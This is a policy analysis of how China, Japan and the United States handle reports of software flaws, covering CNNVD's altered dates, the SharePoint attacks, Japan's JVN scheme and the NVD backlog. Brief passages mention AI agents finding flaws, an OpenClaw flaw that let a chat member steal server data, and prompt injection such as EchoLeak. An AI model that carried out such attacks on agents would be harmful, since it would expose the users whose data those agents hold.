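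Every flaw in the study was already public when CNNVD delayed listing it, so the delays cannot show that the MSS kept a flaw secret from the software's maker. At most, they kept Chinese readers from learning about flaws that the rest of the world could look up. Cary and Del Rosso, however, describe Recorded Future's work as evidence that CNNVD withheld critical flaws reported to it.

CNNVD's later changes to its records are harder to explain innocently. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, published in March 2018, found that CNNVD had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 late entries. The new dates were on average 57 days earlier, which made them roughly the same as the NVD's or earlier. Recorded Future found another 75 late entries from the two months after its original sample ended, and CNNVD had changed 72 of those too. Recorded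 Future also checked some ordinary entries and found no changes. It had not published the full list of late entries, so CNNVD must have searched for them itself.

Recorded Future considers this a tacit admission that the MSS was screening flaws for use in attacks. The new dates are good evidence that CNNVD wanted to hide the delays, but they do not show what happened during the missing weeks. A foreign company had just accused CNNVD of misconduct, so it might have wanted to hide the delays whatever their cause. The new dates could also harm Chinese companies. If hackers had used the Office flaw to break into a company in May 2017, before CNNVD listed it, the company would now appear to have ignored a warning from April.

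### What public databases can reveal

In *Red Vulns Rising*, Edwards, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, looked for the reverse pattern, in which a Chinese database lists a flaw before the rest of the world knows of it. Edwards matched the entries in CNNVD and CNVD to CVE records published since 2011. About 1,400 entries (0.55% for CNNVD and 0.18% for CNVD) were dated earlier than the CVE record, by about three months on average. These flaws were mostly of lower severity.

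The dates are unreliable, so a lead of several months may not reflect early access. CNNVD's entry for a flaw in Ingress-nginx, a component that directs traffic to cloud software, is dated April 2022, 18 months before the CVE record. But its description is nearly a translation of the later CVE text, which suggests that someone wrote or revised it afterwards. Neither database has an accessible log of changes, and staff seem to enter much of the data by hand. Edwards found that one apparent lead of almost half a year came from a mistyped CVE number. CNNVD's alterations in 2017 and 2018 also make its dates harder to trust, because backdating can make a late entry look early.

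Even perfect dates would reveal little about the flaws the MSS keeps secret. The MSS has no reason to publish an entry for a flaw it is keeping for its own use, so the share of early entries could be tiny whether it was keeping hundreds of flaws or none. Bitsight's figures are evidence against the idea that the Chinese databases routinely reveal advance knowledge, but they don't show that China has no such knowledge.

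Public records give better evidence of how officials handle publication. Edwards found no early entries in CNVD after late 2021, when the RMSV began to ban publication before a fix. CNNVD has continued to publish some entries early. NVDB matters most because it receives the compulsory reports, but its records are not published, so outsiders cannot study it in the same way.

### The companies that supply the MSS

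A count of the flaws companies send to the MSS would be more informative. The closest figure is Cary and Del Rosso's estimate that CNNVD's 151 member companies submit 1,955 flaws a year. They estimate that at least 141 of these are critical and that the companies employ at least 1,190 people to look for flaws. CNNVD had 15 member companies in 2016. Top-tier members must also warn CNNVD each year of at least ten critical flaws that they have seen attackers use.

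All these figures are the minimum that companies must submit. Some may submit far more, while others may fall short or send flaws that the maker is already fixing. Cary and Del Rosso think the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws it receives for offensive use. This is reasonable to assume of an intelligence service that asks specifically for critical flaws, but they have no record of such an evaluation.

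The estimate supports the claim that the MSS collects flaws on a large scale. But this supply does not depend on the RMSV, so people who attribute it to the two-day rule are confusing two systems.

### Zero-day counts and reports to foreign makers

Microsoft made the best-known claim about the RMSV's effects in its *Digital Defense Report 2022*. It said that Chinese groups had used more zero-days over the previous year. SecurityWeek quotes the report as saying that this increase "likely reflects the first full year" of the new rules. Microsoft also warned that the rules "might enable" parts of the Chinese government to stockpile reported flaws. The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements* reports that China's Foreign Ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

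The security newsletter Risky Biz lists five zero-days that Microsoft named as possible examples. All were in business software: two in Zoho's ManageEngine and one each in SolarWinds Serv-U, Atlassian Confluence and Microsoft Exchange. Risky Biz pointed out that nobody had found solid evidence for the theory. The examples also fit it poorly. SolarWinds fixed the Serv-U flaw in July 2021, before the rules took effect, so attackers cannot have learned of it from a compulsory report. Contestants had used the Exchange flaw at a Chinese hacking contest in October 2021, so the state could have learned of it there.

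Microsoft's claim has two more general problems. Microsoft wrote that the government must hear of a flaw before the product's maker does, but Duan and Xie's summary does not support this. The claim also rests on a single comparison between years, and Cary and Del Rosso, who broadly share Microsoft's suspicions, concede that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

The number of zero-days that observers attributed to China later fell, from twelve in 2023 to five in 2024, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. The 2025 count had reached ten, out of 104 worldwide, when the company wrote. Recorded Future allows that analysts may be missing cases, but it also suggests that China is saving its best flaws for a crisis. Microsoft had taken a rise in use as a sign of stockpiling. Since stockpiling has been used to explain both a rise and a fall, neither is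 strong evidence for it.

The counts are also provisional. The security company Mandiant counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public, and it expects its figures to change as investigators discover past break-ins. A zero-day that a group uses carefully may be missing from the counts for years.

If the RMSV diverted flaws from makers to the state, researchers in China should have reported fewer flaws to companies abroad. To test this, Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022), in the Atlantic Council study *Dragon tails*, collected the public credits that software companies and open-source projects give to people who report flaws, and looked for changes around the dates of the new rules. They expected any effect to be easy to detect, because Chinese researchers find such a large share of the world's reported flaws. They found that national rules do affect the supply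 of reports in some circumstances, but less strongly and less consistently than one might expect.

This result makes wholesale diversion of flaws unlikely, at least in the first year. Researchers could still have held back a few dozen of their most valuable finds without changing the totals much. A fall in reports would not have proved diversion either. Cary and Del Rosso note that the same study found a sharp drop in reports from certain Chinese companies after the United States put them on a trade blacklist, before the RMSV existed. Recorded Future wrote in *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* that Chinese disclosures to makers were still declining, and inferred that the state was keeping more of them, but it gave no figures for the decline.

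### The Tianfu Cup and i-Soon

Hacking contests provide the closest known links between a flaw that Chinese researchers disclosed and an attack. Chinese teams used to dominate Pwn2Own, an international contest whose organisers pass every winning technique to the maker of the hacked product. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company Qihoo 360, argued publicly that such discoveries should stay in China. Chinese teams did not compete at Pwn2Own the following year, and China launched its own contest, the Tianfu Cup. A 2018 regulation required contestants in China to report their findings to the government first, according to a Bloomberg article that Insurance Journal carried.

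At the first Tianfu Cup, in 2018, a researcher at a Qihoo 360 institute showed an exploit called Chaos that took control of the newest iPhone through its Safari browser. Flashpoint (2021), a threat intelligence company, recounts that Apple received the finding and issued a patch, and that Google's researchers later found attackers using iPhone exploits. Bloomberg's article describes "striking similarities" between the contest flaw and a campaign against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. This is strong circumstantial evidence that somebody passed the exploit on. The contest took place three years before the RMSV took effect and had its own reporting route.

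A leak from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government customers, offers some evidence of what happened to contest flaws later. Risky Biz's *The i-SOON data leak* translates a chat in which the chief executive, Wu Haibo, says he has heard that the public security bureau received the working code for the zero-days from the 2021 Tianfu Cup, and asks whether i-Soon can get it. A colleague replies that it can't, because "the department gave them to Jiangsu", a province on China's east coast. Risky Biz thinks "the department" is the Ministry of Public Security, but considers the MSS's Jiangsu branch a more plausible recipient given its history.

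Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024) concludes from the leak that the Tianfu Cup is likely a source of flaws for the Ministry of Public Security. "Likely" is about right. Wu and his colleague were both passing on secondhand information, but they were writing privately, and both assumed that officials would pass contest exploits to a regional office. The chat does not show what Jiangsu did with the exploits, but it does show that a well-connected contractor could not freely take exploits from the state's collection.

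i-Soon was a supplier of flaws as well. A company presentation in the leak lists it as a third-tier CNNVD member, and BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks, part 2*, from Germany's domestic intelligence service, explains that this obliged it to submit at least five non-critical flaws a year. Margin Research found contract documents in which military and police customers asked i-Soon for the contents of specific email accounts. One company was therefore breaking into systems for the state while reporting flaws to a database that the MSS runs. In March 2025 US authorities charged several of its employees over attacks that they said Chinese intelligence agencies had directed. China rejects the allegations.

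### SharePoint and Microsoft's early warnings

In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies that ran it on their own servers. One victim was the US agency that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes attacks to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and to a third group, Storm-2603, which Microsoft believes with moderate confidence is based in China.

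Suspicion fell on the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which the company gives security firms early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers sooner. The members included at least a dozen Chinese companies. Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that several security experts suspected a leak. The dates explain why:

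- In May, the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated the flaw at Pwn2Own.
- On 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, Microsoft notified MAPP members, according to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, whom Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* cites.
- On 7 July, attackers made the earliest attempts that Microsoft has identified.
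- On 8 July, Microsoft released a patch, which attackers then found a way around, as ProPublica reported.
- On 18 July, Storm-2603 began to install ransomware through the flaws.

The first attempts came before the patch, so those attackers cannot have found the flaw by studying the patch. The dates would fit a leak from a MAPP member, a leak from someone else who had known of the flaw since May, or an independent discovery. The attackers behind most of the break-ins could still have learned of the flaw from the patch, because an incomplete fix shows where to look. Linen Typhoon in particular has usually relied on existing exploits.

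Microsoft investigated whether MAPP had leaked, but its spokesman David Cuddy would not discuss the findings and said only that there were "multiple working theories". According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025), Microsoft no longer gives code demonstrating a flaw to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to their government. These members now get a general written description when the patch comes out, whereas members previously received information at least 24 hours earlier. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said they were not familiar with the changes or the suspected leaks, and called cybersecurity a challenge that countries should address together.

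Microsoft's new restriction is aimed at countries with laws like the RMSV, but even a proven leak from MAPP would not show that the RMSV had caused it. On the narrower reading of the rules, a Chinese security firm that receives details of a SharePoint flaw has no two-day deadline, because it did not make SharePoint. It could pass the details to the MSS as a CNNVD member, report them voluntarily to MIIT, or give them to a hacking group without reporting them officially. In 2012, Microsoft accused a Chinese MAPP member, Hangzhou DPtech, of disclosing information about a serious Windows flaw. Two more Chinese members came under suspicion over the Exchange attacks of early 2021, months before the RMSV took effect.

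The change is still sensible. Dakota Cary, who now works for the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives. The change can reduce the risk of leaks even if Microsoft doesn't know which member leaked, or whether any did, but it also leaves honest security firms in China with less time to protect their customers.

### From access to use

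For a compulsory report to lead to an attack, MIIT must receive a usable description before the maker fixes the flaw. The description must then reach a hacking unit, which must build an exploit and use it before most targets have updated. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared the arrangement to ordering American companies to report flaws to CISA and then telling the CIA and NSA to become partners in CISA's database. The comparison describes China's opportunity well, but it doesn't establish how often anyone succeeds in using it.

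According to *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, Chinese groups concentrate on business equipment from foreign companies such as Fortinet, VMware and Ivanti. The RMSV yields reports of flaws in such equipment only if the maker does business in China and complies, or if someone in China finds a flaw and chooses to report it. It yields many more reports of flaws in Chinese products, and these flaws are most useful for spying on the people who use those products. The Ministry of Public Security, whose targets are inside China, may therefore gain more from the rules than the MSS's foreign operations do. Public research on Chinese hacking would tend to miss attacks through Chinese products, because it comes largely from Western companies with Western customers.

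China's hackers also have other sources of zero-days, and each could account for the known attacks without the RMSV:

- **Their own research.** War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* argues that China relies on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find weaknesses in American systems.
- **Purchase.** Some companies specialise in selling zero-days to intelligence agencies, and Chinese agencies already pay contractors such as i-Soon for hacking.
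- **Contests and CNNVD members.** Both supplied the state with flaws before 2021.
- **Patches.** By comparing old and new versions of a program, attackers can find the flaw that the maker has just fixed, and sometimes a way round the fix.

Better evidence would be a case in which a maker reported a flaw that only it knew about to MIIT, and a Chinese group used the flaw soon afterwards. Investigators would need the dates of the report and the first attack, and would have to rule out a leak from the maker. NVDB's records are closed to foreigners, and a maker that trades in China has little reason to publish its own reports. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that the practice does not exist, though it does mean that estimates of its scale are guesses.

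Chinese officials defend the rules as a security measure. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson told Bloomberg that they aim to prevent leaks and unauthorised disclosure, and that they explicitly support giving information about flaws directly to makers, including foreign ones. The second point is correct, though some Western accounts get it wrong. Neither point addresses what the MSS does with the reports it receives. In the same article, Greg Austin, who has advised governments on Chinese cyber policy, offered a different defence, saying that American agencies also keep flaws to attack other countries' systems and that "China's the same". He was comparing how the agencies use flaws, but China's legal duty to report sets it apart because it gives the state flaws that its own agencies did not find or buy.

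### Flaws found by AI

Companies that use AI to search for flaws could quickly increase this supply. In early 2026, Qihoo 360's security business, 360 Digital Security Group, said its system of AI agents had found close to 1,000 flaws, more than 50 of them high-severity. SecurityWeek's April article *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that the company won that year's revived Tianfu Cup and credited the system with about half of the flaws it identified there. The affected products included Windows, Microsoft Office, Android and the AI agent OpenClaw.

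Some of the claims look doubtful. The company said its agent took only minutes to find a critical flaw in Office (CVE-2026-32190) that everyone else had missed for about eight years. It also claimed to have found a flaw in the core of Windows (CVE-2026-24293), but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with that discovery. The company did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, who analysed the claims for the research group Natto Thoughts, thinks the system speeds up separate stages of the work but does not match the reasoning described for Claude Mythos, a model from the American laboratory Anthropic. He considers Chinese law more important than the technical comparison, because it channels such discoveries to the state.

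The number of flaws found has kept growing. In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi presented Tulongfeng, a new model that 360 says has found 3,432 flaws. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* reports that the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them. In August Z.ai said that more than 1,000 of the flaws its models had found were of critical or high severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Neither company made most of the affected products, so what the government learns depends largely on what they choose to report and on any reporting duties they have as CNNVD members.

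At least one flaw in an AI agent has reached CNNVD, which is under the MSS. In March 2026 Qihoo 360 announced a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw that let an ordinary member of a group chat steal information from the server running the agent. More than 170,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet. CnTechPost's *Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 uncovers high-severity vulnerability in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that CNNVD had confirmed the flaw, and that Qihoo 360 had tested a complete attack and advised OpenClaw's developers on a fix. Gu (2026) describes three more OpenClaw flaws that Qihoo 360 reported soon afterwards, all of which the developers had fixed and published by 8 April.

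CNNVD's confirmation shows that the MSS's organisation knew about the March flaw, but not whether it knew before the fix. The developers also knew, so the MSS could not have expected the flaw to stay usable for long, except on machines whose owners did not update. No public evidence shows that the MSS has used this flaw, or any other flaw in an AI agent, in an attack.

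## Japan Vulnerability Notes: voluntary reports through a public agency

Japan has run a voluntary national reporting system, the Information Security Early Warning Partnership, since July 2004. Unlike Chinese makers, Japanese makers don't have to report flaws they find in their own products. IPA, an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), receives the reports, and JPCERT/CC, an association outside the government, deals with the makers. Together they run Japan Vulnerability Notes (JVN), the website where the public can see the results.

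The scheme is based on ministry notices. METI issued the first in 2004 and replaced it in 2017 with *ソフトウエア製品等の脆弱性関連情報に関する取扱規程*, which it last amended in June 2024. This notice sets out how METI recommends that people handle information about flaws. A separate notice designates the receiving and coordinating bodies, and IPA, JPCERT/CC and four industry associations have turned the recommendations into a detailed guideline. In slides titled *大量パッチ時代の脆弱性対応*, Kawaguchi (2026), an analyst at IPA, describes the Partnership as a voluntary public-private effort and not a statutory system.

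### From the finder to JVN

The Partnership covers software used in Japan, wherever its maker is based, if a flaw could harm many people or an unspecified group. It therefore does not cover a program written for one customer. IPA and JPCERT/CC describe the procedure in an official summary, *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップの紹介*.

A finder fills in IPA's form, and IPA accepts or rejects the report. If IPA accepts it, JPCERT/CC contacts the maker, which checks whether the flaw is real and which products have it. Publication should follow about 45 days after JPCERT/CC first tries to contact the maker, but the maker can ask for longer. JPCERT/CC and the maker agree on a date after weighing the time needed for a fix against the risks of a leak or an attack. On that date, JVN publishes the flaw and the remedy, with the finder's name if the finder wants. JVN may publish nothing if the maker promises to tell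 every user itself.

IPA asks the finder to keep the details from third parties until JVN publishes them. A year after the first attempt at contact, the finder can ask IPA to withdraw that request and, according to the summary's warning to makers, may then publish. This gives makers a reason to finish a fix and limits how long anyone can count on a reported flaw staying secret. In China, a researcher who has waited a year for a fix still needs official permission to publish.

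If JPCERT/CC cannot find an address for a maker, or its messages get no reply, the Partnership publishes the maker's name and asks the public for help reaching it. After three months without a reply, it adds the name and version of the product, and later a deadline. If the deadline passes, a committee of independent experts in law, security and the type of software concerned decides whether JVN should publish the flaw without the maker. The maker can put its case to the committee.

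By June 2026 the Partnership had publicly listed 251 such cases, according to IPA and JPCERT/CC's *ソフトウェア等の脆弱性関連情報に関する届出状況* (2026). Contact resumed in 53 of them, and the committee approved publication in 38. The other 160 were still on the list, nearly all with the product named. An attacker who reads the list learns which products have a flaw that nobody is fixing, but not what the flaw is.

### More reports than the system can finish

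IPA received 182 reports of flaws in software products between April and June 2026, almost three times as many as a year earlier. It also received 65 reports about websites.

| Quarter | New software reports | Reported flaws published on JVN | Reports still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 63 | 35 | 2,348 |
| July–September 2025 | 126 | 49 | 2,413 |
| October–December 2025 | 163 | 83 | 2,466 |
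| January–March 2026 | 141 | 66 | 2,530 |
| April–June 2026 | 182 | 54 | 2,649 |

Most cases miss the 45-day target. Of the 54 flaws that JVN published in the latest quarter, 16 appeared within 45 days of IPA accepting the report. Since 2004 the share has been 28%, and about a quarter of all published flaws took more than 300 days. These delays matter for early access because IPA knows about each flaw throughout the wait. The backlog of 2,649 open reports is large for a scheme meant to get flaws fixed, and it is growing by about 300 a year, though many of the reports may turn out to be minor or mistaken.

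Open-source software accounts for much of the recent increase. IPA counted 79 accepted reports about it in April–June 2026, up from 19 a year earlier. AI tools that search public code could explain this, but IPA doesn't record how finders found the flaws.

### JVN and JVN iPedia

JVN, one of two Japanese databases with nearly the same name, holds the results of coordination. It had 6,418 advisories by the end of June 2026. Of these, 2,523 came from reports by finders and makers under the Partnership. The other 3,895 came through foreign response teams and similar bodies, and some of those involved no coordination by JPCERT/CC. In the latest quarter, 25 of the 67 advisories in this second group were notices that the US agency CISA had already published about industrial and medical equipment.

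JVN iPedia is a far larger catalogue, with 290,167 entries at the same date, according to IPA's *2026年第2四半期 脆弱性対策情報データベース JVN iPedia の登録状況* (2026). IPA has run it since 2007 for administrators to look up flaws in Japanese. It combines JVN's advisories with notices from Japanese makers and translated entries from the American NVD. These sources are already public, so only a JVN advisory that came from a report to IPA can indicate early access.

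### Who in the government sees a flaw before publication

IPA, a public agency under METI, receives every report first, so part of the Japanese state has early access to each reported flaw. IPA's Security Center, which handles the reports, also studies foreign threats and helps victims of state-backed hacking. Kawaguchi writes that the Center's staff include people from the Self-Defense Forces and the prefectural police. This doesn't mean that they read unpublished reports, but the separation between the Partnership and the security services is internal to IPA.

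Other parts of the government see much less. Since April 2018 the Partnership has notified some operators of essential services of flaws and their remedies before JVN publishes them. IPA and JPCERT/CC count 101 such notices up to June 2026, 56 to power companies and 45 to government bodies. Ten of them were sent in the latest quarter, so the practice is speeding up from a very low level. The notices contain information about countermeasures, so that recipients can protect their own systems.

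Beyond that, officials had no general channel. A study group of makers, researchers and security specialists advises on the scheme, and at its September 2025 meeting a member pointed out that the Partnership was not a framework for giving the government information about flaws. The minutes, IPA's *2025年度 情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会 第1回会合 開催結果概要* (2025), also include a warning that the scheme depends on finders coming forward voluntarily and that its balance is delicate. Finders who distrust IPA can report a flaw directly to the maker or not report it at all.

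Foreign governments may also learn of flaws early. JPCERT/CC works with response teams in the countries where makers are based, and it has recently worked more with teams in South Korea, Taiwan and China, mainly on Android products and products with open-source parts. The Chinese team is CNCERT/CC, whose partners include an office of the MSS. JPCERT/CC does not publish how much detail it passes on. In any case, China's two-day rule applies once JPCERT/CC tells a Chinese maker of a flaw, so the maker can be legally required to pass a flaw reported in Japan to a Chinese ministry, while METI's own notice only recommends how to handle the report.

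### The 2025 cyber defence laws

The Diet passed two laws on 16 May 2025 that brought the government much closer to this work. The main one is the Act on preventing damage from unauthorised acts against important computers, generally called the active cyber defence law. Both were promulgated on 23 May. They let the government collect and analyse information about attacks, use certain communications data, and share what it learns with companies. They also allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces to access and disable servers that attackers are using, according to the law firm Miyake's *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026).

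Since 1 October 2026, operators of essential infrastructure have had to register certain important computers with the government and report certain intrusions. Being in a covered industry is not enough to bring a company under the law. Watanabe (2026), a lawyer at Miyake, tells companies to check first whether they are on the government's list of designated operators, and then whether they use the kinds of computers the law covers. The rules on communications data belong to a separate phase. In mid-August the government was still taking comments on its draft guidance, the reporting forms and the exemptions from registration.

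Neither duty requires a maker to report an unpublished flaw in its product, but the government could still learn of flaws indirectly. An operator may report a break-in that turns out to have used a zero-day, and the register would then help officials see who else runs the same equipment. Much as in the European scheme, officials would get early access to the flaw, but only after at least one attacker had used it.

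The law also gives suppliers of equipment, software and cloud services a role, and Watanabe points them to Article 42, on responding to flaws. MLex's *Japan issues guidelines on cybersecurity responsibilities for software companies* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 METI and the National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates government cybersecurity policy, issued guidelines on what they expect of software developers and cloud providers.

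### A route from IPA to the Cabinet Office

Revising METI's notice would bring the larger change for unpublished flaws. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office and the National Cybersecurity Office presented a draft plan for the revision, *サイバー対処能力強化法の施行に伴う告示・ガイドライン見直しの方向性（案）*. Under the plan, the government would receive information about the unpublished flaws it needs to know about to prevent damage to important computers.

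The draft's two purposes for this are to prevent such damage under the new laws and to take whatever action is necessary for サイバー安全保障 (national security in cyberspace). The second purpose is broader than keeping computers safe. The first points to warnings and patches, while the second could also include operations against an attacker's server, since the companion act provides for them and the draft refers to both laws.

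The study group discussed the plan that month. According to IPA's *2025年度 情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会 第2回会合 開催結果概要* (2025), members asked who would decide that a flaw qualified and when, since IPA accepts a report once the form is properly filled in, before anyone has verified the flaw. They also asked for examples of what words such as "promptly" and "necessary" would mean. One participant understood that the maker would also be told when the flaw went to the Cabinet Office, and could ask for special handling in sensitive cases such as zero-day attacks. The minutes don't record an answer from the officials.

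IPA would notify the Cabinet Office promptly of a qualifying flaw even if it had rejected the report or stopped handling it. A participant expected this to apply to flaws in encryption methods and communication protocols and asked whether there were other cases. Such flaws can affect many products at once and often have no single maker who could issue a fix. JPCERT/CC ordinarily presses a maker for a repair while the government knows of the flaw, but when IPA has rejected the report, the government may know of a flaw that JPCERT/CC is not pressing anyone to repair.

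In March 2026, the study group reported that work on the notice was under way and that it expected a matching revision of the guideline in the fiscal year ending March 2027. On 16 July, IPA and JPCERT/CC still listed the 2024 version as the one in force.

IPA also has a second role under the new law, Kawaguchi writes: it sorts and analyses information the government has gathered and helps to share the results. The agency that asks finders to trust it with their discoveries is therefore also part of the government's cyber defence system. There is a good defensive case for this, since whoever warns the power companies should know about flaws in advance, but finders may see it differently.

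### Would Japan keep flaws?

Japan's power to disable servers gives it a reason to keep some vulnerabilities secret. To enter a machine without its owner's help, officials need a password, a known but unpatched flaw, or a zero-day. Attackers often work through hijacked routers and other neglected equipment, which officials can usually enter through an old flaw, but a better-run server might require a zero-day.

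Reports to IPA would be a poor source of flaws for this, because the maker usually knows of the flaw too and the finder may be free to publish after a year. But in slow cases, where a report stays open for 300 days or the maker has vanished, the flaw stays usable for as long as one that an agency found itself. Routers are also the second most commonly reported type of product, at 10% of all accepted reports. If slow cases went to the Cabinet Office under the revised notice, the office would hold usable flaws without having bought or looked for any.

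Nothing in these documents shows that Japan has used a reported flaw in an operation or plans to. They describe how information is passed on, but not a keep-or-disclose process, which would set out who may delay telling a maker, for how long, and who reviews the decision. The United States has a written process for this. The December minutes contain questions about telling the maker, but none about whether the government could ask for a delay. That is the most important question for the revised notice to settle, because the draft would let officials act on flaws for national security as well as protection.

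### Flaws in AI products

METI's notice defines a software product as general-purpose software, or hardware that contains it. An AI agent that people install on their own computers fits that definition, so it needs no special rule. The Partnership would handle command injection or broken authentication in such an agent as it would handle the same fault in a router.

It is less certain whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. The notice defines a vulnerability in terms of attacks, such as viruses and unauthorised access, that affect how a product functions. An attack like EchoLeak seems to qualify, and leaked information is already one of the most common harms in IPA's statistics. A jailbreak fits the definition poorly because no outsider is attacking the user. IPA's quarterly figures don't list AI products separately, so they don't show how often it has had to decide whether such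 reports qualify.

The Partnership may handle a hosted agent differently, because it treats a system that runs on a website as a web application if its visitors are mainly in Japan. IPA contacts the operator of a web application directly and asks for a repair within about three months. These repairs are quicker than repairs to software. Of the 18 flaws closed in the latest quarter, operators fixed 15 within 90 days. But JVN does not list these flaws, and the operator need not publish anything, although IPA asks it to consider doing so if personal data may have leaked. A Japanese company could therefore repair a serious flaw in its online assistant without any public record, even though IPA knew about it.

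JVN publishes flaws in the software around AI models. Between April and June 2026 it carried advisories on CrewAI, a toolkit for building teams of agents, and on Ollama and SGLang, two programs for running language models. All three came through the foreign channel, and JVN posted them as alerts because JPCERT/CC had not coordinated a fix with the makers. Of the 44 advisories from the Partnership's own reports, none has an AI agent in its title. The closest is a flaw in a browser extension for the translation service DeepL. In this quarter at least, Japan learned about flaws in AI tooling from abroad and had little visible early access to them.

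IPA's study group has considered AI more as a tool than as a product with flaws. In September 2025, a member urged the group to plan early for generative AI, including its use in checking flaws. In the group's survey of makers, included in the March 2026 report, many said they already used generative AI to write and review code. They complained of unexpected faults in the output and of staff who could not judge it.

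Kawaguchi is more worried about volume. He expects AI to find serious flaws faster than people can sort them, and thinks IPA and JPCERT/CC could stop functioning under the load. He argues that finders would probably test widely used Western software first, leaving programs sold only in Japan until later. He would choose which software to examine based on its importance in the Japanese market, let each industry set its own priorities, and move away from central handling. These are his personal views, but the growing number of open reports supports them. Moving away from central handling would also conflict with the government's plan, which depends on IPA seeing flaws centrally and selecting those the Cabinet Office should know about.

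## The US National Vulnerability Database and its backlog

The backlog at Japan's IPA consists of flaws that the public doesn't know about yet. At the end of 2025, the United States had a backlog about ten times as large, but it consisted of published flaws in the NVD that nobody had fully described. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, has run the database since 2005. The fullest account of what went wrong is the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), published in May with NIST's objections attached.

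### What analysts add to a record

A new CVE record reaches the NVD automatically, usually within an hour of publication. NVD analysts, who work for a contractor, then add detail to it, which NIST calls enrichment. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes the steps:

1. The analyst reads the sources that the record cites, labels them by type and searches the web for others.
2. The analyst chooses a weakness type from a shortened version of the standard catalogue.
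3. If the flaw has no severity score, the analyst gives it one under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The analyst may also add a score if the existing one does not fit the public facts.
4. The analyst lists the affected products and versions in a machine-readable format called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE).
5. A second analyst checks the result before it goes onto the website and into the data feeds.

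The product list matters most to defenders. An administrator with thousands of machines cannot read every CVE record, so a scanner compares the product names in the NVD's feed with an inventory of installed software and raises an alert when they match. Without the list, the scanner may miss a published flaw.

The product list also takes up most of the analysts' time, especially when a product is not yet in NIST's dictionary of standard names. Makers can propose names only by email, and analysts process each request by hand. Some makers write their own product lists, but even large companies have struggled with the format, so analysts have to redo the work. CISA produced such lists for a few months but stopped in December 2024, partly because they took so long, and NIST is now the only government source for them.

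Severity scores are easier to find elsewhere, since nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVE records include one. The inspector general also questioned the value of an extra score, after having three specialists score 69 flaws, with two people assessing each. The pairs agreed on only eight (12%). That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because pairs counted as agreeing only if they made the same choice on every component of the score, and different choices can produce similar totals. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and double-check their scores. Even so, the NVD's and Microsoft's scores for EchoLeak differed by almost two points, so an independent score is better understood as a second opinion than as a correction.

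### How the backlog formed

Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up. Their employer held a contract reserved for small businesses, but a larger company bought the employer in January 2021, making it ineligible for renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 and had until February 2024 to find a replacement. They did not find one in time, and enrichment almost stopped when the contract lapsed. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

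The NVD had also lost about half its money. CISA had contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year and gave nothing in 2024. The inspector general wrote that the official in charge of the NVD was unwilling to ask for more, and that NIST's leaders transferred funds only after enrichment had been at a near standstill for over a month. NIST's lawyers called this unfair, saying that the division had asked for money and received about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, while NIST's laboratory budget fell by about $20 million. Those two payments replaced little more than half of what CISA would have given over two years at its 2023 rate. The shortfall doesn't explain why NIST failed to replace a contractor in the 19 months after it learned of the problem.

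NIST's lawyers also pointed to the spread of AI and the surge in discovered flaws around the time the contract lapsed. The surge made recovery harder but did not cause the sudden stop in February 2024.

In May 2024, NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. At the start of June, it had about 13,000 unprocessed records. Clearing them in four months meant processing 3,250 a month on top of new arrivals, or about 6,200 a month in total, according to the inspector general's calculation. NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. Even with every analyst fully trained and working only on enrichment, the team could have processed around 5,300.

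At 5,300 records a month, a full team at NIST would have fallen 900 short each month and ended September with about 3,600 left. If new records had kept arriving at the same rate, the team would have finished in mid-November, so the target was unrealistic, but only by about six weeks. NIST did not have a full team, and it also assigned analysts to other work, such as answering emails. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000 records.

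Full staffing would no longer be enough for NIST to keep up with new CVE records. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, or about 3,500 a month. The inspector general expected more than 60,000 new records in 2026, but the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). That is more than 9,000 a month, and a fully staffed team processing 5,300 a month would handle little more than half of them.

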